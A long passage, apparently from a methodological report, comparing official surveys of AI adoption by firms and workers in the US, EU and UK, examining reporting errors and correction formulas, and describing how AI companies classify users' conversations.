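| Information technology | 41% | Document analysis | 47% |

Firms use AI least in distribution, production and sourcing. This helps explain the low figures under the old wording, which asked about production. Use is also narrow within firms. Among those using AI, 57% have it in three or fewer functions and 65% limit their workers' use to three or fewer tasks.

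The percentages cover only firms that use AI, which are 18% of all firms. The 52% of these firms that use AI for sales and marketing are therefore about 9% of all firms.

In the supplement, 23% of firms reported that workers used AI for tasks, but only 18% reported using AI in a business function. The same person answered both questions for each firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* interprets this as evidence that AI spreads from below as well as from above, because some workers use it without formal adoption by the firm and some firms adopt it without workers using it for tasks. That may well be right, but some respondents who report that staff use AI for writing may also answer "no" for the business because they don't think a few chatbot drafts count as the firm using AI. The answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

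The supplement comes closer than most official surveys to asking about delegation, because it asks whether AI supports, replaces or creates work tasks. Of the firms using AI, 66% say it only supports tasks that people still do. Among firms that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. Because each answer covers a whole firm, a firm in which AI drafts one letter a month unaided can give the same answer as one in which it handles half the correspondence.

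The supplement also includes a question on employment. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% of respondents said AI had increased total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. Two years earlier the answers were almost the same, at 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. These are probably percentages of firms using AI rather than of all firms, since 5.4% of answers to the first supplement reported a change, when only about 5% of firms used AI.

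### The EU survey of enterprises

National statistical offices in the EU survey enterprises about technology every year, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, combines the results. The AI figures cover businesses with at least 10 employees, so they exclude the very small firms that make up most of the American sample. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The 2025 rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

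Those figures are already out of date. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the German statistical office Destatis, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) shows a rise of 17 percentage points in a year, to 55%. The share is 83% among Finnish firms with at least 100 employees and 96% in publishing and information services, where a yes-or-no question now yields almost no information. The Finnish office also adopted a new industrial classification on the day it published these figures, so its industry tables begin a new series in the same year as the large increase.

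The EU survey asks which AI technologies an enterprise uses and for what purposes. The most common technology across the EU in 2025 was analysing written language, used by 11.8% of enterprises. Others include generating text or speech and converting speech into a form that computers can read. These technologies resemble activities, so a statistician could roughly map several of them onto categories such as summarising or writing.

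The purposes are easiest to see in a single country's results. Ireland's Central Statistics Office, in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 20.2% of Irish enterprises used AI in 2025, and gives the share of all enterprises using it for each purpose. Dividing by 20.2% gives the share among AI users, which is the form of the American figures:

| Purpose in the EU survey | Share of all Irish enterprises | Share of those using AI |
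|---|---|---|
| Business administration | 7.8% | 39% |
| Marketing or sales | 5.4% | 27% |
| ICT services | 5.4% | 27% |
| Research, development or innovation | 5.4% | 27% |
| Accounting or financial management | 4.7% | 23% |
| Production processes | 3.3% | 16% |
| Logistics | 1.5% | 7% |

All seven rows are purposes within paid work, so they would have the same code on the purpose axis proposed for AI use. They correspond to the American business functions, and both lists resemble COPP, the little-used UN classification of what producers spend money on.

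Marketing is at 27% in Ireland and 52% in the United States, but the surveys' lists of uses differ too much to show that American firms are more inclined to use AI for marketing. The EU list used in Ireland has seven purposes. The American list has 15 functions, with marketing and strategy as separate items and no general heading for administration. AI-using firms in Ireland ticked 1.7 purposes on average. People tend to tick more boxes when the list is longer, so measures of how broadly firms use AI are comparable only between surveys with the same list.

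European figures by sector show the same concentration as American ones. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* reports, apparently from the 2024 survey, that nearly 49% of firms in information and communication used AI, as did more than 30% in professional, scientific and technical services. Every other sector was below 16%.

German firms may use AI more than American firms do, but these surveys cannot establish it. Germany's rate was 37% for firms with at least 10 employees, compared with 33.5% in October 2026 for American firms with 100 to 249 employees. However, the EU form lists technologies, which may remind respondents of something they use, while the core question in the American BTOS calls for one yes or no about a two-week period. A firm that uses AI only for its quarterly accounts can truthfully answer no in most rounds of the BTOS.

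Official surveys give different figures even within the EU. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* describes a poll from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys, in which 42% of small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger ones said they used AI or algorithmic management. That is more than double Eurostat's 20%. Part of the difference is due to timing, given how fast use rose in Germany and Finland between 2025 and 2026. The Eurobarometer figure also counts algorithmic management (software that assigns or monitors work), which some respondents would not call AI.

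The British government runs a separate survey with fewer firms and more questions. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 and held 50 longer follow-up interviews. They asked which business areas used AI, what percentage of staff used it, how often, and what human input or oversight there was. The percentage of staff lets statisticians estimate how many people use AI without assuming that everyone in an AI-using firm does. The oversight question covers something close to delegation. The survey's weakness is its small sample, which leaves few interviews for each combination of industry and firm size.

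### What people use AI for in the EU

The EU survey of households and individuals is the largest official source on the purposes of AI use, because it covers work, study and private life with the same question. Most countries hold the interviews in the second quarter and ask people aged 16 to 74 about the previous three months. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of this age group had used generative AI tools in 2025. The share was 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. It was 48% in Denmark and 18% in Romania. It was 35% among men and 30% among women, and 49% among people with higher education compared with 26% among those with a medium level.

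Users then say whether they used generative AI for private purposes, work or formal education. Private use was the most common overall. Among users aged 16 to 24, 62% used it for formal education, and more than half of users in each age group from 25 to 64 used it for work. Eurostat's text describes these as shares of people, but they must be shares of users, because total use could not be as low as 33% if more than half of everyone aged 25 to 64 used generative AI for work. Even as shares of users, the figures show that many people use it for both work and private purposes.

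When non-users were asked their main reason for not using AI, 64% said they had no need for it, 14% weren't sure how to use it, 9% hadn't known the tools existed, and 7% mentioned privacy or security.

The 2027 survey will ask about the same three purposes as the 2025 survey, so the results will be comparable. The European Commission's regulation requires countries to deliver the data by 5 October 2027. The file will contain one record per person, including occupation, education and age, so analysts will be able to compare, for example, the shares of clerical workers and managers who use AI for work.

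The survey lists only three purposes, so "private" has to cover recipes, medical worries, companionship and tax. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, interviewers already ask whether people used the internet privately to look for health information, search for a job, do their banking or find information about products, but none of these questions mentions AI. Following each one with a question about whether the respondent used a generative AI tool for that activity would divide private use into recognisable parts without needing a new list, much as the technology column in European time diaries does for daily activities.

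The regulation mentions AI in one other place, a question about online learning material. The question covers learning for educational, professional or private reasons, and gives AI tools used specifically for learning as an example. Someone who practises Spanish with a chatbot should tick this box and the one for private use of generative AI, so adding the two totals would count that person twice.

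### What American workers use AI for

The Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS) is the Census Bureau's survey of households every two months. Its March 2026 round produced the figure of 55% of workers. The leading tasks among the 11 it asked about, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, were:

| Task | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Searching for information or technical help | 37% |
| Writing communications, documentation or instructions | 32% |
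| Generating ideas | 32% |
| Interpreting, translating or summarising information | 31% |
| Administrative tasks | 27% |

Fewer workers used it for coding, customer support or logistics. These figures are the best official evidence on the activity axis, and most of the items would fit the activity categories proposed earlier. "Administrative tasks" is an exception, since a clerk who has AI write a routine letter could tick both that and writing.

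The survey is also one of the few official sources on how often people use AI. Of the 55% of workers who use AI at work, 24% had used it every day in the previous week, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. Daily users are therefore about 13% of all workers. Among those who use AI at work, 30% of men and 17% of women were daily users. A survey that only counted users would have missed most of this gap, which is much larger than the gender gap in Europe's figures for any use.

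The bureau then asked people who had used AI in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, 31% said one to two, 15% three to four and another 15% more than four. One in ten reported saving no time, and 3% said they needed extra time because of AI. If each answer is counted at the midpoint of its range, with five hours saved for the top group and one hour lost for those who needed extra time, the average user saved about 1.8 hours. Spread over all workers, that is about 0.7 hours each, or 1.8% of a 40-hour week. Bick and his colleagues estimated 2.2% of work hours for the same quarter from a different sample. The similar results are reassuring about the samples, but they are weaker evidence of the time actually saved, because both estimates rest on workers' guesses.

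HTOPS covers only paid work, so it cannot show how workplace use compares with use at home. The published results break the answers down by education, sex and age, but not by industry or occupation.

### Why 18% of firms and 55% of workers are compatible

The firm figure gives a corner shop and a national bank equal weight, while the worker figure counts their employees. Weighting the firm figure by employment makes the two figures more comparable. A statistician multiplies the rate of AI use in each size class by that class's share of employees, instead of its share of firms, and adds up the results.

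The October 2026 rates that Willison plotted and the distributions that Allen gives together show how it works. The rate for the smallest class in the table is approximate because the survey splits that class into four groups, with rates between 21% and 24%.

| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | about 23% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
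| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

The average weighted by firms is 0.95 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7, or about 23%. Weighting the same firms by employees gives 0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7, or about 34%. The second figure is still too low, because the top class includes both companies with 300 employees and companies with 300,000. In the supplement, between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

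For early 2026, weighting by employees and counting only workers who used AI in the previous week as users narrows the gap to 32% versus 39%. The supplement's answers about workers' tasks seem to close the rest of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 41% of employment is in firms where workers use AI for tasks.

The 39% and 41% figures do not agree, because the 41% counts everyone employed at firms that use AI, including people who never use it themselves. For the two surveys to match, about 95% of employees at those firms would have to be users, which is hard to believe of a supermarket or a hospital. If half were users, the firm survey would imply that about 20% of workers use AI, half the share that workers themselves report. Weighting and frequency explain why both published figures can be right as answers to their own questions, but they do not account for the whole difference.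 At least some of it must come from what respondents know and choose to report.

Figures by industry show the same pattern. Allen sets the Census figures for firms beside those of the Real-Time Population Survey, the online survey that Bick and his colleagues run, which asks people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Both columns are for the end of 2025:

| Sector | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI at work |
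|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, so either one gives a similar picture of where AI is spreading. But the ratio between them ranges from less than two in professional services and information to almost four in wholesale, so a fixed multiplier would not convert one into the other. The ratio in wholesale may be high because many office workers there use chatbots for emails, which their managers don't think of as the firm's use.

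Firm size explains only part of the gap between two surveys of AI use by firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty put AI use at 78% in November 2025, weighted by employment, with 1,032 responses. The Census figure is 18% when weighted by firm. Allen attributes a considerable share of the difference to the larger firms in the Atlanta sample. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points, so the other 46 must have other causes.

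The Atlanta and Census figures most likely differ because the surveys ask different questions. The Atlanta survey asks executives about seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing, and counts a firm that uses any of them. Its figure for text generation with large language models alone is 54%. Its respondents are senior leaders, who probably know more about their firms than the people who fill in government forms, but may also feel some pressure to appear up to date. Allen sensibly treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools, and the Census figure as the best estimate of how many businesses have adopted AI.

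### What no official survey records

The five axes show where each of the main surveys stops:

| Survey | Sector | Occupation | Purpose | Activity | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS core questions | Yes | No | Paid work only | No | No |
| BTOS supplement | Yes | No | Paid work only, by business function | Tasks of workers using generative AI | Whether AI supports, replaces or creates tasks in the firm |
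| EU enterprise survey | Yes | No | Paid work only, by business function | Partly, as technologies | No |
| EU household survey, 2027 | Optional | Yes | Private, work, formal education | No | No |
| HTOPS, March 2026 | Not published | Not published | Paid work only | 11 tasks | No |

No survey in the table fully breaks down AI use by both purpose and sector. Surveys of firms record the sector but cover only paid work. The EU household survey records the purpose, but each country can decide whether to record the person's industry. A health ministry would find no official figure for how much nurses use AI for patients' notes and how much for their own exams. Making the industry variable compulsory would improve the survey with little extra work, since interviewers already ask about the person's job to code the occupation.

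None of these surveys counts uses. A firm that used AI once in two weeks gives the same yes on the BTOS as a firm that used it ten thousand times. HTOPS records days of use, which is better, but a day with one question counts as much as a day spent entirely with a chatbot. Asking people for a number would probably fail, because few could say whether they had sent 40 requests last week or 90.

The American supplement and the British survey ask firms general questions about the role of AI and of human oversight, but no official survey appears to ask users how much of a particular task they delegated to AI. ITU's expert group left delegation out of its five priorities for household surveys, so the next round of questionnaires may not ask about it either.

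A survey could cover much of this by asking what the respondent last used AI for, whether it was for a job, what they asked it to do, and what they did with the result. People remember one recent occasion much better than a typical month. Someone who uses AI once a week would count as much as someone who uses it 20 times a day, so the answers would describe users rather than uses. Weighting each answer by a rough frequency, such as daily, weekly or monthly, would correct most of that, and HTOPS already asks how often people use AI.

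## Errors in what people and firms report

A survey's margin of error, such as the 1.6 percentage points in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), doesn't account for wrong answers. Some people wrongly say they don't use AI, and others wrongly say they do. The first mistake seems more common, so most surveys probably undercount AI use, but the direction of the error depends on its cause.

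### AI that people don't notice

A bank clerk whose software flags suspicious payments may work with AI all day without knowing it. If a survey question covers any use of AI, she answers no, and the survey undercounts use. Her answer would be correct in a survey limited to conscious use, as ITU's subgroup recommends. Advertising can cause overcounting, for example by leading someone to count a "smart" thermostat as AI when it only follows a timer.

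*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares two European surveys from 2024. In one, interviewers asked workers face to face whether they used generative AI in their jobs. In the other, ICT managers or senior ICT staff answered online questions about AI in their firms. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers reported roughly half as much use as German and Austrian workers. The paper attributes some gaps of this kind to back-end systems that individual workers never see. Part of the gap isn't an error, because the firm survey covers more kinds of AI than the worker survey. For example, a clerk asked about generative AI would be right to leave out a fraud detector.

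### Short uses that people forget

Researchers studied this problem in other digital media before chatbots became widely used. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, gathered studies that had both asked people about their use of digital media, mostly phones and social media, and logged it. Across 66 comparisons, the average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so people's reports accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in their logged use.

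Parry and colleagues also found that the self-reported average fell within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 cases. It was too high in 23 cases and too low in 23. Forgetting therefore doesn't reliably push estimates of total use in one direction, so no standard correction would work. Accurate reporting is hardest for things people do often and in the middle of other things, such as asking a chatbot a quick question.

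For AI, the studies are small, but they suggest people remember how much they use it better than what they use it for. In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) recruited people through a company intranet and Instagram. Ninety-three answered a survey, and 24 donated their ChatGPT histories. To protect privacy, Voncken didn't link anyone's answers to their logs and instead compared the 24 histories with the answers of 24 survey respondents.

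Survey answers matched the logs more closely on how much people used AI than on how they used it. Sessions per day and minutes per session hardly differed, and respondents reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs showed. Short paragraphs were 54 percentage points more common as the typical request in the survey than in the logs, while single short sentences were 42 points more common in the logs. The median respondent selected two kinds of task, but the median log contained four. Coding and translation were each about 40 points more common in the logs.

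One-line requests for a word or a command are easy to forget, so surveys probably miss many of them. But a 42-point difference between groups of 24 is about ten people, and the groups may have had different habits. The logs also cover each donor's whole exported history, whereas survey respondents were probably thinking of recent months.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, avoided the first of these problems by comparing 52 people's answers with logs of their prompts, about 140,000 in total. They defined eight roles that a chatbot can play in personal questions. In four of them the user asks the AI for a judgement, a decision or a finished message, and in the other four the user asks only for help in reaching or writing their own. Participants ranked the roles they used most before seeing any analysis, and only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent role.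 Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers.

People were more likely to underreport handing judgement to the AI than asking it for help. Having the AI make a decision was the most common role in the logs but ranked third in people's reports. Using it to think through a moral question ranked second in the reports but second to last in the logs. When a role that hands over judgement was among a person's top three in the logs, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for roles that only ask for help.

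People may therefore understate delegation even when they report adoption correctly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have understood the roles differently from how the software applied them when labelling their prompts. After seeing the results, 92% agreed they were accurate. This is some reassurance, but people often accept a computer's description of them.

### Uses that people would rather not admit

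Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tested for it by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but the students' estimate for their peers was about 90%. The researchers then asked a second group of students to explain this gap. That group mostly pointed to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*.

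In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the true share of students who use AI is probably close to 90%, while granting that nobody can be sure without seeing students' computers. The evidence for a number that high is weak. As Imas describes it, the survey asked students about a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI, a typical student uses it, so everyone could truthfully say that a typical friend does. Students may also notice classmates who use ChatGPT more than those who don't. The second group was explaining a gap the researchers had already told them about, so its answers show only that students find shame a believable reason for it.

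There is better evidence that students hide AI use from people they know. Most of the 19 computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) concealed it from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight were comfortable telling close friends, or people who used AI openly themselves. Students who hide AI use in person may still report it in an anonymous survey.

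Imas points out that employees might overstate their AI use if their company encourages it. Social desirability probably lowers the figures from universities and may raise those from firms where managers track AI use.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, could check answers to a sensitive question against logs. They studied Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, where using a chatbot may break a study's rules. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI to help with a study.

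Another 1,996 workers took part in a list experiment, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. Each worker saw two lists of statements and reported only how many on each list were true. The sensitive statement was added to one of the two lists, chosen at random. For example, if the average count for a list is 1.20 without the sensitive statement and 1.34 with it, about 14% of people must have counted that statement. The actual estimate was 14.2%, and chance could explain its difference from the direct answer.

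The logs showed that 68.4% of the 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and donated their histories had used it to help with a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers were weekly users. If those users resembled the donors, at least 43% of all the workers had used AI in this way, nearly four times the share who reported doing so.

Forgetting fits the gap better than shame does. If shame were the main reason, the list experiment should have closed much of the gap. AI had helped with only 1% of the donors' 712,930 submissions, and the average donor had made about 1,750 submissions over up to three years. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help with two or three may well not remember. The 68.4% may also be too high, because software identified the assisted submissions, and one mistaken label among a worker's many submissions is enough to count that worker as a user.

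### One manager answering for a firm

In a survey of firms, one person reports on everyone else's use of AI. She often doesn't know about staff who use chatbots on their own accounts, which lowers the estimate. If staff hide their use from her out of embarrassment, promising her confidentiality can't correct the error, because she doesn't know her answer is wrong. She may also count a tool that the firm pays for but nobody uses, which raises the estimate.

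*From Exposure to Adoption* found that in some of the groups it compares, firms reported a lot of AI use and workers reported little. In a smaller number of groups, workers reported far more than firms did, probably because employees had started using generative AI informally. The first pattern doesn't prove that managers exaggerate, because firms' reports also include back-end systems that managers know about and workers don't.

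The size of the error depends on the question as well as the firm. If a survey asks whether anyone at the firm uses AI, a manager who knows of one user can correctly answer yes, and the manager of a 3,000-person company will usually know of one. If it asks what percentage of staff use AI, the owner of a three-person shop can answer accurately, but the manager of the large company can only guess. It makes more sense to ask managers what the firm buys and in which business functions it uses AI, and to ask workers about their own use.

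### A manager's job and a management task

The largest study so far to link survey answers to AI logs comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In April 2026 it began surveying a random sample of Claude users about AI and their work. It then linked their answers to their Claude use between mid-May and early June, sampling up to 20 sessions per person. It dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people. They don't represent the public, or even all Claude users. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers.

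Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The 23% comes from people stating their occupation, while the 4% comes from software that matches each session to the occupation that normally does such a task. When a sales manager asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet formula or write advertising copy, the survey counts her as a manager, but the software assigns the session to another occupation.

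If managers accounted for 23% of all sessions, matching their share of respondents, management tasks could make up at most 4 ÷ 23, or about 17%, of their Claude use, even if nobody else asked for help with such tasks. This limit is rough, because the 4% seems to describe Claude's sessions in general, and managers may have been more likely than others to answer the survey. If their true share of sessions were half as large, the limit would be about 35%, so most of their use would still be for something else. Anthropic interprets the gap the same way.

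A classification therefore needs separate variables for a user's occupation and the task done with AI. Inferring users' jobs from their tasks would suggest that managers hardly use Claude, and would attribute their sessions to programmers, writers and clerks. Researchers also cannot use the logs to check whether people stated their occupation correctly, because a teacher whose sessions all look like programming may be building a website for the school.

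Anthropic also asked people what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were consistently higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic has seen people do with Claude. The gap may not be exaggeration, because the survey question was about what AI could do, while Anthropic's usage logs cover what people have used one company's product for. Anthropic adds that not everybody does every task listed for their occupation, and that its survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more.

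### The correction formula

If statisticians know how often people answer wrongly, they can correct the total. They need two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of real users who say yes, and *specificity* is the share of non-users who say no. Then:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose that 60% of adults use chatbots, that 80% of users say so, and that 95% of non-users correctly say no. The survey will show 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.50. To go back from the observed share to the true one, statisticians rearrange the formula:

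true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. The correction raises the figure by ten points, about six times the Pew Research Center's margin of error of 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.75 also widens that margin to about 2.1 points, before allowing for uncertainty about the two rates.

False yeses matter most for rare uses. Suppose 2% of people use AI for some purpose, and 80% of users and 5% of non-users say they do. The observed share would be 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.5%, and more than three quarters of those who say yes would be mistaken or careless. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked participants at the end of an online survey whether they had used AI to fill it in. Nobody recruited through Prolific said yes, but 38.8% of those recruited on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for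 small online jobs, did. A check for copied text had also flagged most of them, but the researchers suspect that some had ticked answers at random, perhaps with a script.

The formula fails when sensitivity differs between groups and statisticians apply one average to everyone. Take two age groups of equal size, in both of which 60% of people use chatbots. Younger users nearly always say so, while many older users forget or don't think that their use counts:

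| | Younger adults | Older adults | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Observed share | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| Share after correction with the average sensitivity | 72% | 48% | 60% |

The correction gives the right total but the wrong share for each age group. The survey showed an 18-point age gap where none exists, and the correction widened it to 24 points. The total is right only because the two groups use chatbots at the same rate. If the true shares were 80% for younger people and 40% for older people, the same correction would give 64% overall instead of 60%, because younger people, who answer more accurately, would make up two thirds of users.

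Errors in reported AI use probably differ between groups. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an American study of 495 adolescents, found that those with higher vocabulary scores were less likely to under-report their social media use. If the same holds for AI, surveys will overstate the gap in use between more and less educated people.

Sensitivity can also change over time. Imas expects the shame around AI to fade as schools settle on rules for it. If sensitivity rose from 80% to 90% while true use stayed at 60%, the observed share would rise from 50% to 56%, and journalists would report growth. Sensitivity also differs between questions, so statisticians cannot apply the rate for one question to another. If 43% of Prolific workers had used AI on a study and 11.3% admitted it, that question's sensitivity was about 26%, far below the 80% assumed here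 for chatbot use in general.

### Examples, indirect questions, short periods and logs

The easiest remedy is to name concrete examples in the question. This helps most with AI that people don't notice or don't think of as AI. A worker who says no to "artificial intelligence" may say yes to "a tool such as ChatGPT, or the assistant in your email program". But examples also steer people towards the uses they mention, and a new list can make results no longer comparable with earlier ones, as the Census Bureau's change of wording did. Examples also do little to prevent forgetting. Cheng and colleagues described each role in plain language, and most people still misjudged their own habits.

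**Indirect questioning** addresses only embarrassment. Asking about peers is easy, but it measures what people believe about others. A list experiment measures the respondents themselves, but it needs a much larger sample. In the Prolific study, its confidence interval was about 9 points wide with 1,996 respondents, while the direct question's was 5.6 points wide with 504, so the list would need roughly ten times as many people as the direct question to be equally precise. It also doesn't reveal who said yes, so analysts can compare large groups but can't link the answer to anything else about a person.

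Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025) that indirect questions sometimes confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive. They also don't help when respondents don't know the answer. In an interview by Kapoor of UC Berkeley, a researcher who had surveyed students indirectly about cheating with AI called the results conservative, partly because students still had to recognise when their use broke the rules. Indirect questions are best kept for occasional studies of uses that carry a real stigma.

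There is better evidence for shorter recall periods. In the screen media study, an app on the adolescents' phones recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. They reported 1.44 hours when asked about the past year, about 12% less, and 1.63 hours when asked after the tracking had ended. Knowing about the app may have made them pay more attention, so an ordinary survey might not be as accurate. The result still supports asking about the past week or the most recent use. A shorter period counts fewer occasional users, so a survey should use the same period every year.

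Of these remedies, only donated logs can show what people actually did. People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect the histories of 300 ChatGPT users, who also answered a survey about what they used it for. An employer can do something similar with its own records. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) describes a study at Microsoft that asked product managers how often they used generative AI and, with their consent, collected the company's data on how often they actually did.

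People who donate their chat histories differ from other users, however. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their conversations from Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, with users who didn't. Single people, long-standing users and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users were less likely to. The researchers adjusted their results with a model of who donates, but such models rest on assumptions about why people refuse. A donated history also covers only one service, and 76.5% of the donors recruited through Prolific used another chatbot more than once a month.

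The bigger problem is that *Bowling with ChatGPT* and Sehgal and colleagues both recruited donors from people who had already said they used ChatGPT, which excluded users who deny using it. Such studies can show how well users describe what they do, but they can't measure sensitivity, the share of actual users who say they use it, which a national adoption figure needs.

To measure sensitivity, the share of actual AI users who report their use, a statistical office would have to ask a random part of its sample for access to records, including people who said they don't use AI. Phone screen-time logs would suit this better than chatbot histories because everyone with a smartphone has them, although they miss use on a work computer. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within five points takes about 250 actual users in each group that the office wants to correct separately. In the Prolific study,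 27% of the eligible ChatGPT users donated their histories. At that rate, the office would have to approach more than 900 users per group, and the general public may be less willing to share records than paid research participants.

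## How AI companies classify their users' conversations

AI companies can measure what people use AI for from their own records of users' requests, without a survey. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all done this in much the same way. The company takes a sample of conversations and removes names and other identifying details. A language model labels or summarises each one, and software matches the result to a list of categories. Researchers check some of the matches against human judgement or invented test cases, and the company publishes the share of conversations in each category.

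The companies make different choices at nearly every step. Their figures for the share of use for work range from about 14% to more than 80%.

### What goes into the sample

*How People Use ChatGPT* covers individuals' accounts up to July 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI turned this work into a regular series called Signals, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the coverage to September 2026. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenAI's business customers. Anthropic has published several editions of its Economic Index, and Google published its ATLAS study in July 2026. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise*, published in May 2026, takes much of its method from a 2025 study of the company's Copilot assistant.

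| Study | Data from | Sample | Products covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Up to July 2025 | 1.5 million conversations | ChatGPT accounts of individuals |
| OpenAI, Signals | July 2024 to September 2026 | Regular samples of messages | Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts |
| Chatterji and colleagues | October 2025 to March 2026, for tasks | 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations | ChatGPT Enterprise |
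| Anthropic, latest Economic Index | Spring 2026 | A slice of conversations every day | Claude chat, its agents Cowork and Claude Code, and direct use of its programming interface (API) |
| Iscenko and colleagues, ATLAS | 6 to 19 April 2026 | 14.7 million interactions | Gemini app, AI Mode and unpaid use of the Gemini API |
| *AI in the Enterprise* | June to September 2025 and February 2026 | About 5.5 million sessions | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat |

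The dates a sample covers can affect its results. Earlier editions of Anthropic's index each used about a week of data. For the March 2026 edition, PPC Land reports, the company took a million conversations from 5 to 12 February. It now samples every day, which can reveal changes that a single week would miss. Anthropic found that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. Google's two-week sample includes that peak.

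Microsoft's main sample of work activities contains 15,000 conversations from each day of one week. Office workers presumably use Copilot much less on weekends, but Saturday and Sunday make up two sevenths of the sample. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the sample overrepresents weekend work.

Google drew about 5 million interactions from each of three products and weighted them by how much people use each product. Without the weights, requests from software developers through the API would have counted as a third of all use.

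Every company also excludes some conversations. OpenAI (2026) excludes people who have opted out of having their data used for training and those who give their age as under 18, so the Signals figures miss most school homework. Google drops requests shorter than 10 tokens. People tend to forget these one-line questions when they answer surveys, so both kinds of source can miss very short uses. Microsoft excludes schools and universities, as well as conversations that its rules require it to keep within the EU.

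### Labels and clusters

OpenAI has a model label each message directly. To identify work messages, it asks the model to answer 1 or 0 to whether a message seems likely to relate to work or employment. The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of everything else. The Harvard economist David Deming, a co-author of the study, explains in the newsletter forklightning that the researchers labelled single messages because some people use one ongoing conversation for many topics. Since a message such as "make it shorter" means little alone, they also let the model read the ten messages before each one. They didn't tell it the user's occupation or education, although Deming thinks that would probably have improved its guesses.

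The critical review on the Thoughtful Technologist site, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, tested this prompt on an invented conversation that was entirely about work but ended with a casual remark. The model answered 0, meaning non-work. One test is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the error can only lower the published share for work. If the model labels every "thanks" as non-work, it mislabels the ones that end work conversations and gets the others right.

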